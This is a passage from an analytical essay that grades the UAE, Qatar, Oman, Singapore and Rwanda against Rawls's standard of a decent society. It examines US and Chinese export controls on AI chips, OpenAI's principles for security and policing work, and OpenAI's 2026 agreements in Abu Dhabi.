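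Some of the RSF officers had defected to the Sudanese army, which benefits if people blame the UAE. But the Colombians have no such obvious motive, and the videos and company records don't depend on anyone's loyalty. A bigger weakness is that the UN mission's September findings concern individuals and entities linked to the UAE, not necessarily the Emirati state. Human Rights Watch provides most of the missing evidence by pointing out that the recruits passed through government bases and that Emirati law requires private security companies to coordinate with the authorities. It is hard to believe that foreign fighters trained on a military base without the government's knowledge.

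On this evidence, the UAE fails the questions about conduct abroad. Rawls allows war only in self-defence, and the UAE doesn't claim to be defending itself in Sudan.

A defender of the UAE could reply that liberal states have done similar things. On page 53 of *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls lists elected governments that the United States helped overthrow, including those of Chile, Guatemala and Iran, and he accepts that real peoples may have "somewhat dirty hands". This is a good reason to ask the same question about every customer, including the United States, but it is a weaker defence of Emirati support that appears to have continued after the killings in El Fasher. Colombian fighters were using a second Emirati training site in 2026, according to allAfrica.

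#### Punishment of dissent

According to The Intercept, the State Department's report for 2024 on the United Arab Emirates listed credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and repression of people in other countries. Emirati law allows life imprisonment or death for speech that causes "damage to national unity". In July 2024 the state news agency announced that a court had given 43 people life sentences in a mass trial of critics, many of whom were already in prison. The government says they ran a secret terrorist organisation linked to the Muslim Brotherhood.

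The government also acts against critics who live abroad. Freedom House cites the case of the poet Abdulrahman al-Qaradawi, whom Lebanon sent to the UAE in January 2025 after he posted a video criticizing Arab governments. Two months later, UN experts were still asking the UAE to reveal what had happened to him.

Secret detention would fail Rawls's test even if some of the people convicted in 2024 were dangerous. His criteria let a decent state limit dissent to the framework of its own idea of justice, but they do not let it make people disappear. Rawls doesn't require a free press, so the UAE's marks don't change with its rise from 164th to 158th of 180 countries in the 2026 Reporters Without Borders press freedom index (State Media Monitor, 2026).

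#### Migrant workers

Foreigners make up the overwhelming majority of the UAE's population, and most need an employer to sponsor their residence. Whether this amounts to forced labour depends on how easily they can leave. A government does not fail Rawls's test just because workers are poorly paid. A badly paid cook who can resign and fly home is not a serf, but her position is much closer to serfdom if she owes a recruiter a year's wages and her employer keeps her passport.

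In the government's favour, UAE law prohibits forced labour, forbids employers to keep workers' passports and requires many employers to pay wages through a system that officials monitor. But the UAE bans independent trade unions, so workers have few safe ways to report an employer who ignores those laws. Nobody has a reliable count of how many workers are in the cook's second situation. "Doubtful" seems a fairer mark than "fail", although a developer whose product would manage work permits should investigate further.

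#### Surveillance and the customer

In 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using the messaging app ToTok to spy on people. In 2020 Bill Marczak of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware, connected the app to Sheikh Tahnoon through G42, the AI company he chairs. A former G42 engineer later told WIRED that AI analysed all of ToTok's voice, video and text chats for anything the government considered suspicious. ToTok's founders denied spying, and G42 declined to comment for The Intercept's account of the affair. The engineer is anonymous, but Marczak's earlier findings do not rely on that testimony.

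Surveillance alone would not show that the UAE falls below decency. Privacy is among the rights in Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration, but democracies intercept messages too. Surveillance is much more serious in a country that imprisons people for what they write. This evidence also concerns OpenAI's main local partner, so it is relevant to judging the customer as well as the country.

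#### The Federal National Council

The UAE's best candidate for a consultation body is its Federal National Council. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its 40 members, and citizens the rulers have selected as voters elect the other half. The council discusses bills and can question ministers, but it cannot block a law.

The UAE's Federal National Council cannot veto laws, but Rawls asks only that rulers listen and give reasons. Half of the council's members are women, which also counts in the government's favor. A more serious problem is that foreign residents have no seats, although most laws apply to them. Since Rawls leaves open who counts as a member of a people, a defender could argue that these residents belong to another people and should look to their own government. That might be plausible for someone who stays two years, but it is much less plausible for a foreign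 resident who was born in Dubai.

The clearest test of the council came in 2011, when more than 130 Emiratis petitioned the president for a fully elected council with real legislative powers. This was very moderate dissent, since the petitioners wanted to improve an institution the state itself had created. Within weeks the authorities arrested several activists, including at least one signatory, the engineer Ahmed Mansoor. Rawls would have required the authorities to give the petitioners a reasoned answer, and a second one if they were still unsatisfied.

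#### Where the UAE falls

The UAE is not a decent society in Rawls's sense. It also isn't a benevolent absolutism, which must be peaceful and respect human rights. If the findings on Sudan are right, the UAE is an outlaw state. If they are wrong, its treatment of critics would still disqualify it as a decent society, and it would be at best a doubtful benevolent absolutism.

Rawls's label "outlaw state" concerns how a state treats other peoples and its own weakest members, and a pleasant life for the majority does not offset mistreatment of either group. The label can therefore apply to a country where millions of people live safely and practise different religions, even if it sounds too harsh and most of them would probably rather live there than in many democracies.

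### Whether any real state is decent

Rawls's only example of a decent society was the imaginary Kazanistan, but others have suggested real ones. Förster reports that the political scientist Michael Doyle proposed Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, the UAE and possibly Bhutan, and thought Oman fit best. Doyle concluded that decent hierarchical societies exist but are few. The international relations scholar Chris Brown suggested Singapore as a "mildly authoritarian" example.

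Förster made the most systematic attempt, after conceding that no existing regime meets Rawls's criteria in full. The search was therefore for "aspiring decent" regimes, which generally respect the basic rights but sometimes fall short. It worked in steps:

1. Remove states that do not control their own affairs.
2. Remove democracies, including flawed ones.
3. Remove states that fail to secure any one of four groups of rights: life, liberty, property and formal equality.
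4. Remove states whose political system had not been stable for at least five years.
5. Score the remaining states on those rights and on political participation, using data for 2000 to 2009.

Of the nine states that reached the last step, Qatar and Singapore qualified, Oman qualified "with deficits", and the UAE did not qualify. Bahrain and Kuwait had failed an earlier step because of repeated reports of abuse in detention that the authorities rarely punished.

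The method is careful, but it leaves out much of Rawls's test. It does not examine conduct abroad, on the grounds that peaceful behaviour follows from a decent system at home. This assumes part of what the test is meant to establish. A state can also pass on participation with only elections, parties, consultative institutions or access to the ruler, so a monarch who receives petitions could qualify without having to answer them. Qatar passed only on a weak reading of formal equality, under which sisters may inherit half as much as brothers.

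Huseby judged partly the same period and compared Qatar in most years between 1978 and 2006 to a benevolent absolutism. The two classifications differ mainly over how much participation is enough. Huseby's seems closer to Rawls, who requires governments to answer dissent. In 2007, only 50,000 Qataris in a country of well over a million people could vote, and they were electing a council that advised on municipal affairs.

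Nobody has yet identified a state that clearly passes the test on all fifteen questions. The standard can still be useful, since no state fully meets liberal standards of justice either. But a developer should not assume that a well-run monarchy is decent merely because Rawls showed that one could be.

### Qatar, Oman, Singapore and Rwanda

The marks for Qatar, Oman and Singapore are based mainly on Förster's evidence from 2000 to 2009, with some important later events, so they are a starting point for an assessment rather than a current rating.

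| Test | Qatar | Oman | Singapore | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace abroad | Pass, disputed: neighbours accused it of supporting armed Islamists | Pass: known for mediation | Pass: no foreign wars of its own | Fail, disputed: UN experts reported its troops fighting beside rebels in Congo |
| Basic rights | Doubtful: abuse of migrant workers, despite reforms | Doubtful: generally respected, but with weak protection from discrimination | Pass, disputed: caning, and bans on some religious groups | Fail: reports of torture and disappearances |
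| Law and courts | Doubtful: judges serve at the government's discretion | Doubtful: the sultan has the final word | Pass, disputed: leaders have used lawsuits against critics | Doubtful: courts are weakest in political cases |
| Consultation | Fail: the emir appoints the national council | Pass for citizens: an elected council advises, but not on defence or foreign affairs | Pass: regular elections with opposition members | Disputed: elections and public dialogues, but little real opposition |
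| Dissent | Fail: little room for criticism of the emir | Fail: arrests of critics | Doubtful: tight limits on protest | Fail: prison for opponents |
| Likely class | Benevolent absolutism at best | Benevolent absolutism | Closest to decent | Outlaw state, if the Congo findings are right |

The most important dispute about whether Singapore passes the test concerns caning, which its courts impose for many offences. Article 5 of the Universal Declaration prohibits cruel or degrading punishment, and Rawls accepts that article, subject to interpretation. If caning counts as a grave violation, Singapore fails to protect a basic right and cannot be decent. But its courts impose the punishment publicly and under a known law, so it would be strange to class Singapore with a state that tortures prisoners in secret. Singapore also has a stronger claim than the others to consult its people. The same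 party has governed since independence, but citizens vote in real elections and opposition candidates win seats.

Oman comes close for a different reason. All adult citizens can vote for its Consultative Council, which reviews economic and social laws and can question some ministers, and the sultan has travelled the country to hear complaints. These practices resemble Kazanistan's more than anything in Singapore does. But the state has arrested people for criticizing it online and in the street, and consultation is much less useful if people don't know which complaints are safe to make.

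The dispute over Rwanda is mostly about facts. In 2024 UN experts estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were operating in eastern Congo alongside the M23 rebel group. Rwanda has denied supporting M23 and says it is defending itself against militias that include perpetrators of the 1994 genocide. A real threat could justify some defensive action, but not helping rebels seize Congolese cities. Rwanda and Congo signed a peace agreement in June 2025, and Rwanda's mark could improve if its troops leave and stay out.

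### How a grade can be wrong

Closed states produce less evidence against themselves, because people who fear the police are less likely to answer a survey honestly and researchers may be unable to enter the country. A lack of evidence therefore shouldn't count as meeting the test. The same caution applies when a source shortens its coverage, since a problem it no longer reports may still exist. Freedom House's 2026 entry on the UAE gives scores without the detailed reasons included in earlier editions, and the State Department cut several topics from its human rights reports in 2025.

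Sources that seem independent can also share the same data. The Cato Institute (2025) publishes a freedom index for 165 places with separate scores for movement, religion and the rule of law, but some of those scores come from V-Dem. Our World in Data also uses V-Dem for its human rights measure. A developer that found all three in agreement might count them as independent confirmation when they largely rely on one source. Förster's marks draw heavily on State Department reports, and the department may treat an ally more gently than a rival. A developer does better to trace each claim back to whoever interviewed the victims or examined the documents.

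A test with fifteen requirements also magnifies small errors. If an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a decent country on each requirement, and the errors are independent, the country has only about a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of passing all fifteen. In practice the errors are not independent, because the sources overlap, so the true figure could be considerably higher. Still, a developer that refuses every government with one bad mark will refuse some decent ones. It makes sense to require strong evidence to fail a government on a minor point, and less evidence where wrongly passing a government could help it torture people.

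A correct grade can also go out of date. In 2012 Förster thought that Qatar would move closer to a consultation hierarchy when it elected most of its Advisory Council. Qatar held those elections in 2021, but a 2024 referendum abolished them and let the emir appoint every member again. A company that signed a ten-year contract in 2022 mainly because the council was elected would have lost that reason within three years.

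For the UAE, the main change was in the evidence. In April 2025, a month before OpenAI announced its Emirati partnership, a UN panel published its annual report on arms and money flowing into Darfur. The report mentioned the UAE only for its role in peacekeeping, and Emirati officials cited this as proof that nobody had substantiated the allegations, according to Reuters' *UN panel investigates Emirati links to seized weapons in Darfur* (2025). But the panel was still investigating how mortar rounds exported to the UAE had reached Darfur. A cautious developer could have marked the UAE's conduct abroad as "doubtful" that month. El Fasher fell in October, and by the end of 2026 the same mark would have been much too generous.

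## What export licences decide and what they leave open

In July 2026, two months after Human Rights Watch published its first findings on the UAE and the Colombian fighters in Sudan, the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into one of its most trusted groups of countries for exports. The two judgements don't directly contradict each other, because export officials and human rights researchers look for different things. But a developer that treats an export licence as proof that a customer is acceptable needs to know what the officials checked.

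### How the licensing of AI chips works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the American system of controls on civilian goods with military uses. An exporter of AI chips works through roughly five steps:

1. It finds the item's category on the government's control list. The most advanced AI chips have their own category, and so do the servers that contain them.
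2. It looks up the destination. BIS sorts countries into overlapping groups, with close partners in Group A and countries that raise particular worries, such as missile programmes or an arms embargo, in Group D.
3. It checks whether an exception lets it ship without applying for a licence.
4. It checks the buyer and the intended use, because BIS can require a licence for a particular company or purpose in almost any country.
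5. If it still needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also decides how hard a licence is to get. An application will probably fail under a presumption of denial but has a real chance under case-by-case review. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China.

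No comparable system covers access to models. In January 2025 BIS created a category for the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted open-weight ones. It never enforced the control and abolished the category in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Morrison Foerster. Sanctions and the rules on particular buyers still apply, but a developer doesn't need a chip licence to let an Emirati ministry use a model that runs in Texas.

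Chips are easier to control than models because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and a large AI system needs thousands of them. A file of weights can cross a border in minutes, and a customer of a hosted model receives only its answers. Chip controls therefore affect some forms of service much more than others. ChatGPT can serve residents and ministries abroad from computers in the United States, but local inference requires advanced chips in the customer's country, even if the government runs a large open-weight model on its own machines.

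### The country tiers of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to set limits on chip sales to most of the world at once. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes what amounted to three tiers. Eighteen "key allies and partners" could buy without limit. "Countries of concern" such as China stayed under tight restrictions. The UAE and everyone else fell in between, with these main allowances:

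- Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards any national limit.
- Buyers without special status could together import up to 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security.
- A company that met American security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years.

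Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) lists the 18 members of the top tier, which included Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and France. The White House said it chose them because they had "robust technology protection regimes" and technology sectors aligned with American security and foreign policy interests. All 18 hold competitive elections, but that was not enough to qualify, since Poland, Portugal and India also hold them and were in the middle tier with the UAE.

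Human rights did have a small place in the scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), lists aiding human rights violations, "such as through mass surveillance", among the dangers of advanced AI, alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Companies that wanted higher limits also had to promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. A buyer's promise is weak protection unless somebody checks that it is kept, though it gives the seller something to enforce.

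None of this took effect in practice. Technology companies and several partner countries protested, and the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it.

### How the UAE joined the trusted group

The same month, the US and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI. Under a preliminary deal, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to The Express Tribune's *US allows Nvidia to resume some chip sales to UAE, report says*. Each year's imports could be ten times the basic national limit in the abandoned rule, although that rule would also have let approved companies exceed the limit. BIS issued the first Nvidia licences under the agreement that autumn.

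Progress was slow after that. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* blames disputes within the administration, which held up chip exports, and Iranian drones and missiles, which made it dangerous to build data centres in the Gulf. In July 2026 the administration removed most of the remaining obstacles on its own side with a new rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Its main provisions are these:

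- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, can receive advanced AI chips without a licence. State-owned companies and government contractors do not share this approval automatically.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can receive the chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep this status.
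- Eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, can receive the chips for their Emirati operations, together with other controlled goods such as thermal cameras for guarding data centres.
- Other companies can ask for approval, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

BIS also promises to look favourably on applications to export chips and servers that involve MGX, the investor in OpenAI and Anthropic.

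BIS's reasons include that the UAE has helped the United States in "countering the malign activities" of Iran and its allies, and played a "key role" in the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. BIS also notes that the UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States, strictly controls trade in sensitive goods, and has an American export control officer working in the country. None of the rule's reasons concerns how the UAE treats the people who live there, and the rule does not mention Sudan.

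The new status gives the UAE much more than permission to buy chips. It puts the country alongside long-standing NATO allies, in a group that includes neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that the UAE is the only country in the group outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their controls on weapons technology. Membership of the group is about as close as export law comes to Rawls's idea of an equal member in good standing. BIS gave that standing to the UAE as a useful ally, whereas Rawls would have reserved it for societies that are at least decent.

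### The decisions of November 2026

On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it would authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. According to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), 100,000 of them are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in the country. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence" in official documents.) The division matters to a developer because an American operator can cut off a customer who misuses its own computers, but can't cut off someone who misuses QAI's.

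A week earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security had closed a gap in the controls on China that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in third-country data centres when they could not import them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to ship chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

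Data centres that already rent out more than this to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Operators must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. BIS exempts systems that recommend products or posts because it thinks they pose less of a threat to national security.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters meet reporting requirements.

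| Decision | Security | Alliance | Trade | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country tiers, January 2025 | Keep advanced AI from hostile states | No limits for 18 allies and partners | Have the world's AI run on American technology | Mass surveillance named as a danger; assurances from some buyers |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | The UAE's own export controls | Help against Iran | Investment of over $1 trillion in the US | None |
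| Remote access, November 2026 | Weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation | Possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion | Promote American technology for legitimate business | None in the summary |
| Qatar deal, November 2026 | Checks on customers and on access to the chips | History of security cooperation | $1.2 trillion economic partnership; trade surplus | None in the announcement |

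These priorities can rank countries in almost the opposite order from Rawls's test. Among the real states examined earlier, Singapore came closest to decency, and the UAE was probably an outlaw state. Yet by the end of November 2026, a Singaporean company needed a licence to import the most advanced chips, as did a company in Brazil, an electoral democracy, while the Emirati defence ministry did not. BIS had a reason for this, since a country can treat its people well and still be a convenient place for smugglers. But the result doesn't rank governments by how much they deserve to be trusted with AI.

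#### China's draft controls

China has proposed controls of its own, with more emphasis on models. Its draft of 16 October 2026 covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse.

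The draft would leave a Gulf ministry with most of its Chinese options. The ministry could keep using models whose weights are already public, and could use newer ones over the internet. A Chinese company might have to wait for a licence to install a restricted model on the ministry's own computers, which would make the substitution argument slightly weaker for on-site installations.

### Rules that do include a rights test

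Export law can take human rights into account. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its current powers, includes "the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy" among the country's foreign policy interests, as CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, points out. US officials generally approve sales of crime-control equipment, such as handcuffs, fingerprint readers and lie detectors, unless there is civil disorder in the importing country or a risk that the buyer will use the goods to violate human rights. In 2020 BIS told its officials to consider human rights in most other licence applications too.

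The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods addresses surveillance more directly. It lets a member state require a licence for surveillance technology that is not on the EU's control list, if the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must report it to the authorities, who then decide whether the sale needs a licence. But these rules cover only products specially designed for covert surveillance. A general-purpose language model is designed for many uses, so a ministry could use one to sort intercepted messages without the developer having sold a surveillance product in the legal sense.

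Such tests have stopped some sales. After the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, the US Congress suspended licences for crime-control equipment to China. In 2019 BIS restricted exports to eight Chinese technology companies, including the facial-recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii, over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. These measures have not been limited to rival countries. In 2021 BIS imposed similar restrictions on NSO Group, a spyware company in Israel, a close US ally.

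Licensing authorities seem to refuse few ordinary applications. In 2017, before the current EU regulation, the Dutch news site De Correspondent counted 317 permits for surveillance technology and 14 refusals in the member states that released figures, a refusal rate of about 4%. This rate may understate the effect of licensing, since companies are unlikely to apply when they expect a refusal, or overstate it, since some of the countries with large surveillance industries disclosed nothing.

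A rights test also depends on sellers having to apply for a licence. The July rule makes the Emirati government eligible to receive crime-control goods, among many others, under an exception that replaces individual licences. Sellers have to meet the exception's conditions and keep records, and BIS can still require a licence for a dangerous use or buyer. But BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, and for each of those an official could have asked what the buyer wanted the goods for. Freifeld quotes a former Commerce official who noticed the same effect on the arguments about G42 and China, and who said that without licences to discuss, there is no longer room for debate within the administration.

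### Whether a licence settles the moral question

A developer's executives may feel that the decision to serve the UAE is above their station. The argument for leaving it to the government runs like this:

1. In a democracy, the elected government should decide how the country deals with other states.
2. Export licensing is one of the ways it does so.
3. A company that refuses a customer the government has approved puts its executives' judgement in place of the government's.
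4. So once officials have approved a customer, the company should treat the matter as settled.

The argument has some force. Officials see intelligence that OpenAI never will, and they have to balance one relationship against many others. If Washington relies on Emirati help against Iran, a joint refusal by unelected American AI companies could undermine a policy that voters can judge at the next election. A developer that campaigns for export controls, as Anthropic does, may also seem inconsistent if it accepts the government's authority only when a licence is refused.

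However, the third step treats permission as an instruction. The July rule lets Apple receive AI chips in the UAE, but nobody would accuse Apple of defying American foreign policy if it never built a data centre there. If the government ordered a company to supply an ally in an emergency, refusing would conflict with a public decision. Governments can also press companies without ordering them. A developer that turned down a customer the White House favoured might suffer for it, but that wouldn't show that refusing was wrong.

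Approval also settles only what officials have examined, so a company can't hold them responsible for problems outside their review. In the Emirati case, BIS examined the alliance, the trade and the risk that chips would leak to other countries. It did not include the abuses that the State Department had documented among its published reasons.

A defender of deference could reply that BIS based its decision on American foreign policy interests, which by statute include human rights, so officials may have weighed the abuses in private and found them less important. That is possible, but it is a lot to assume when the rule gives several other reasons in detail. A developer that wants to rely on this reply could ask the Commerce and State Departments whether anyone assessed how Emirati agencies treat residents, and what they found. A serious assessment that officials were willing to share would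 be a good reason to give their judgement more weight.

American elections give the US government authority over American companies, including the authority to forbid a sale, but they can't give it the right to consent on behalf of a blogger in Dubai whose messages the police want to read. The blogger had no vote in the American election and has very little say in the UAE's decisions, so neither government can claim to consent for them.

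Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to the July rule on more specific grounds. According to Freifeld, she said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters. Such a purchase would not by itself show that private gain had influenced officials, but if it had, the argument from democratic authority would lose much of its force, because it assumes that officials act for the public.

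How far a developer should defer therefore depends on the risk. BIS is much better placed than OpenAI to judge whether chips in Abu Dhabi will end up serving the Chinese army, and a developer would need unusually good evidence to disagree with it. But the developer has no official finding to defer to on the treatment of residents. Suppose the Abu Dhabi police asked OpenAI to run a model on its Emirati computers that sorts residents' private messages by political opinion. OpenAI is on the list of approved companies, and the police could even receive chips themselves. US officials might not have looked at the project before it began, so OpenAI would have to judge for itself how the police were likely to use the results.

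## Judging the use and writing the conditions

A government's grade isn't enough to decide whether to sell to it. The UAE government wants OpenAI's help with food permits, but its police might also want help sorting residents' messages. If OpenAI went by the UAE's grade alone, it would have to accept both requests or refuse both.

The grade still matters, and it matters more as the use comes closer to force, detention or the loss of a home. An importer whose crate of dates is wrongly flagged by a model loses some money and can complain without much fear, but in a country with secret detention, someone whose private message is wrongly flagged may disappear, and asking why may be dangerous. A developer could therefore reasonably supply a permit checker to the governments of both Singapore and Abu Dhabi, but supply a tool that summarises case files for detectives only to Singapore.

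### OpenAI's principles for security and policing

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles on 8 July for the company's current and future work in national security and law enforcement, including its contract with the Pentagon. The principles don't cover work for a food authority, an oil company or a school, which is still subject to OpenAI's general usage policies. OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International in a letter that those policies forbid customers to use its services for torture or mass domestic surveillance, or to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive domains without human review.

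#### Who is eligible

In its principles, OpenAI holds that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, and that "regimes unaccountable to their populations" should not. That alone would seem to exclude the Emirati security services. But OpenAI also says that some American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For these countries, strategic alignment may count but "should not decide the question by itself". OpenAI will also consider democratic governance, human rights, oversight, the legal framework and the risks of the particular deployment.

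OpenAI assigns no weights to these factors and sets no minimum for any of them. A government that imprisons its critics could still qualify if OpenAI thought the alliance important enough and the deployment safe enough. Rawls's test is stricter because a decent society has to secure every right on the list. But it is more lenient about elections, since OpenAI might count their absence against a government like Kazanistan's and Rawls would not.

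The principles do treat democracies differently on one point. OpenAI accepts that hard choices about force and privacy belong to governments that answer to their publics and act within a democratic rule of law. The UAE's government doesn't meet that condition, so OpenAI would have to judge those choices itself. This seems right, because the case for deferring to a government on these choices depends largely on its public's ability to correct it.

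The security partners OpenAI named in July were all democracies or European Union bodies, so it is hard to tell how the company would apply the passage on other allies.

#### What OpenAI will not support

The excluded uses are the firmest part of the document, because they apply "regardless of the partner":

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** This includes inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people in order to disadvantage them, retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights, and fabricating evidence.
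- **High-stakes decisions without human judgement.** A model may not decide by itself that someone meets the legal standard for arrest, or should lose an essential service.
- **Force without human judgement.** This covers systems that pick and attack targets without appropriate human authorization.
- **Evading law or oversight.** OpenAI also puts war crimes and other gross violations of human rights under this heading.

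OpenAI defines "domestic" to include everyone within a state's jurisdiction, which matters in a country where most residents are foreigners. A system that sorted their messages by political opinion so that police could punish the senders would clearly be prohibited.

Other wording is weaker when the customer also writes the law. OpenAI excludes "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, but a ruler can authorize monitoring by decree. It excludes retaliation for the "lawful exercise of rights", but Emirati law makes some criticism a crime. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it means rights under international law, which would protect a critic in Dubai, or rights under local law, which would give that critic very little protection. The ban on domestic surveillance also leaves out the monitoring of exiles, although some operations against them would count as gross violations. The exclusions don't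 cover military targeting as a category, which is a serious gap when the customer is the UAE, given its apparent role in Sudan.

Near the end, OpenAI writes that it should not deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use. This is the most demanding passage for the UAE, because it is hard to name anyone who could oversee how Emirati state security agencies use AI. The Federal National Council cannot block a law, the courts are not independent and the press is not free. On a strict reading, the passage would stop OpenAI from supplying those agencies at all, but on a loose one, an internal inspector who reports to the national security adviser would be enough.

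#### When OpenAI would leave

OpenAI has the most discretion over ending a partnership. It says only that it *may* act, and only on misalignment that is "sustained or systemic", so a single grave abuse may not be enough. It sets no deadline for acting. It expects its decisions to build up a kind of case law but promises to share those precedents only within the company, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether OpenAI treats an Emirati agency as strictly as a Canadian one.

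### The Abu Dhabi agreements

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi with the crown prince present. None is described as a security or policing deal, so the July principles don't appear to cover them. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) publishes the state news agency's account.

#### Checking permits

The permit system works roughly like this:

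1. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement, which runs the project, takes a set of regulations and translates them into a form that software can process.
2. Someone applies to import food, and the application reaches the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority.
3. An OpenAI model, running on chips in Emirati data centres, compares the application with the regulations.
4. The system gives an official an assessment, which the official can trace to the governing rule.
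5. The official makes the final decision and remains accountable for it.

This design is sensible because linking each assessment to a rule makes it easier to treat similar cases similarly, as Rawls requires, and an importer who knows which rule caused a refusal can dispute it. The official account includes no promise that applicants will see that rule, but OpenAI could easily ask for this.

The human decision may provide less protection than it seems to. An official who reads 300 assessments a day and finds nearly all of them correct will probably start approving them unread. OpenAI warns in its security principles that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output.

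Little in those five steps is specific to food. If officials replaced the import rules with residence rules, the system could check whether a migrant worker may stay in the country. With media rules, it could check whether a website may keep its licence. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) points out that only one pilot exists and that nobody has announced how many services will follow.

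Abu Dhabi's plans suggest that it wants many more uses of AI in government. Its Department of Government Enablement (2025) advertised "predictive decision processing" for routine approvals on TAMM, the emirate's platform for public services. In February 2026 the department agreed with Inception, a G42 company, to put AI into government procurement and staffing, with "significant scope for expansion". Abu Dhabi aims to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027 (Department of Government Enablement, 2026). These projects need not use OpenAI's models, but a successful food pilot would make it easier to add them.

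Residence permits would deserve a separate decision. A worker could lose both job and home because of a mistake, and has no representative to complain to. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would count an immigration office as law enforcement, in which case its stricter principles would apply.

#### Investment and oil

Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, will use OpenAI's models to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks. The direct danger to residents is small. The agreement could make it easier for other state funds to adopt the same tools. A fund could also use them to pick surveillance companies to buy, though it could do that with human analysts too.

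The larger problem is that MGX's stake in OpenAI already creates a conflict of interest. That conflict may be growing, since Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking a very large funding round with help from Middle Eastern investors when it signed the UAE deals.

The agreement with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, raises a similar worry about money. ADNOC will use an OpenAI platform that coordinates AI agents across its operations. If the platform makes the company more profitable, it will increase the income of rulers who don't answer to voters for how they spend it.

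#### Five years of distribution

OpenAI's agreement with Inception42, another G42 subsidiary, has the most potential for misuse. For five years, the two companies will promote OpenAI's models across government, business and education in the UAE, and Inception42 will provide consultants and other services. The official account mentions no exception for the interior ministry or the intelligence services.

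If a police force became a customer this way, OpenAI ought to apply its security principles. But it might depend on Inception42 to tell it what the police wanted. Inception42 belongs to G42, whose chair is the national security adviser, so it would be vetting agencies close to its parent company's chair. OpenAI has promised in its OpenAI for Countries programme that nobody will gain access without its direct approval. It should apply that promise to each government body that Inception42 brings in, and ask that body directly what it plans to do.

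### Whether AI strengthens autocrats

The best-known evidence that AI helps an autocratic government stay in power is about facial recognition in China before language models became common. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

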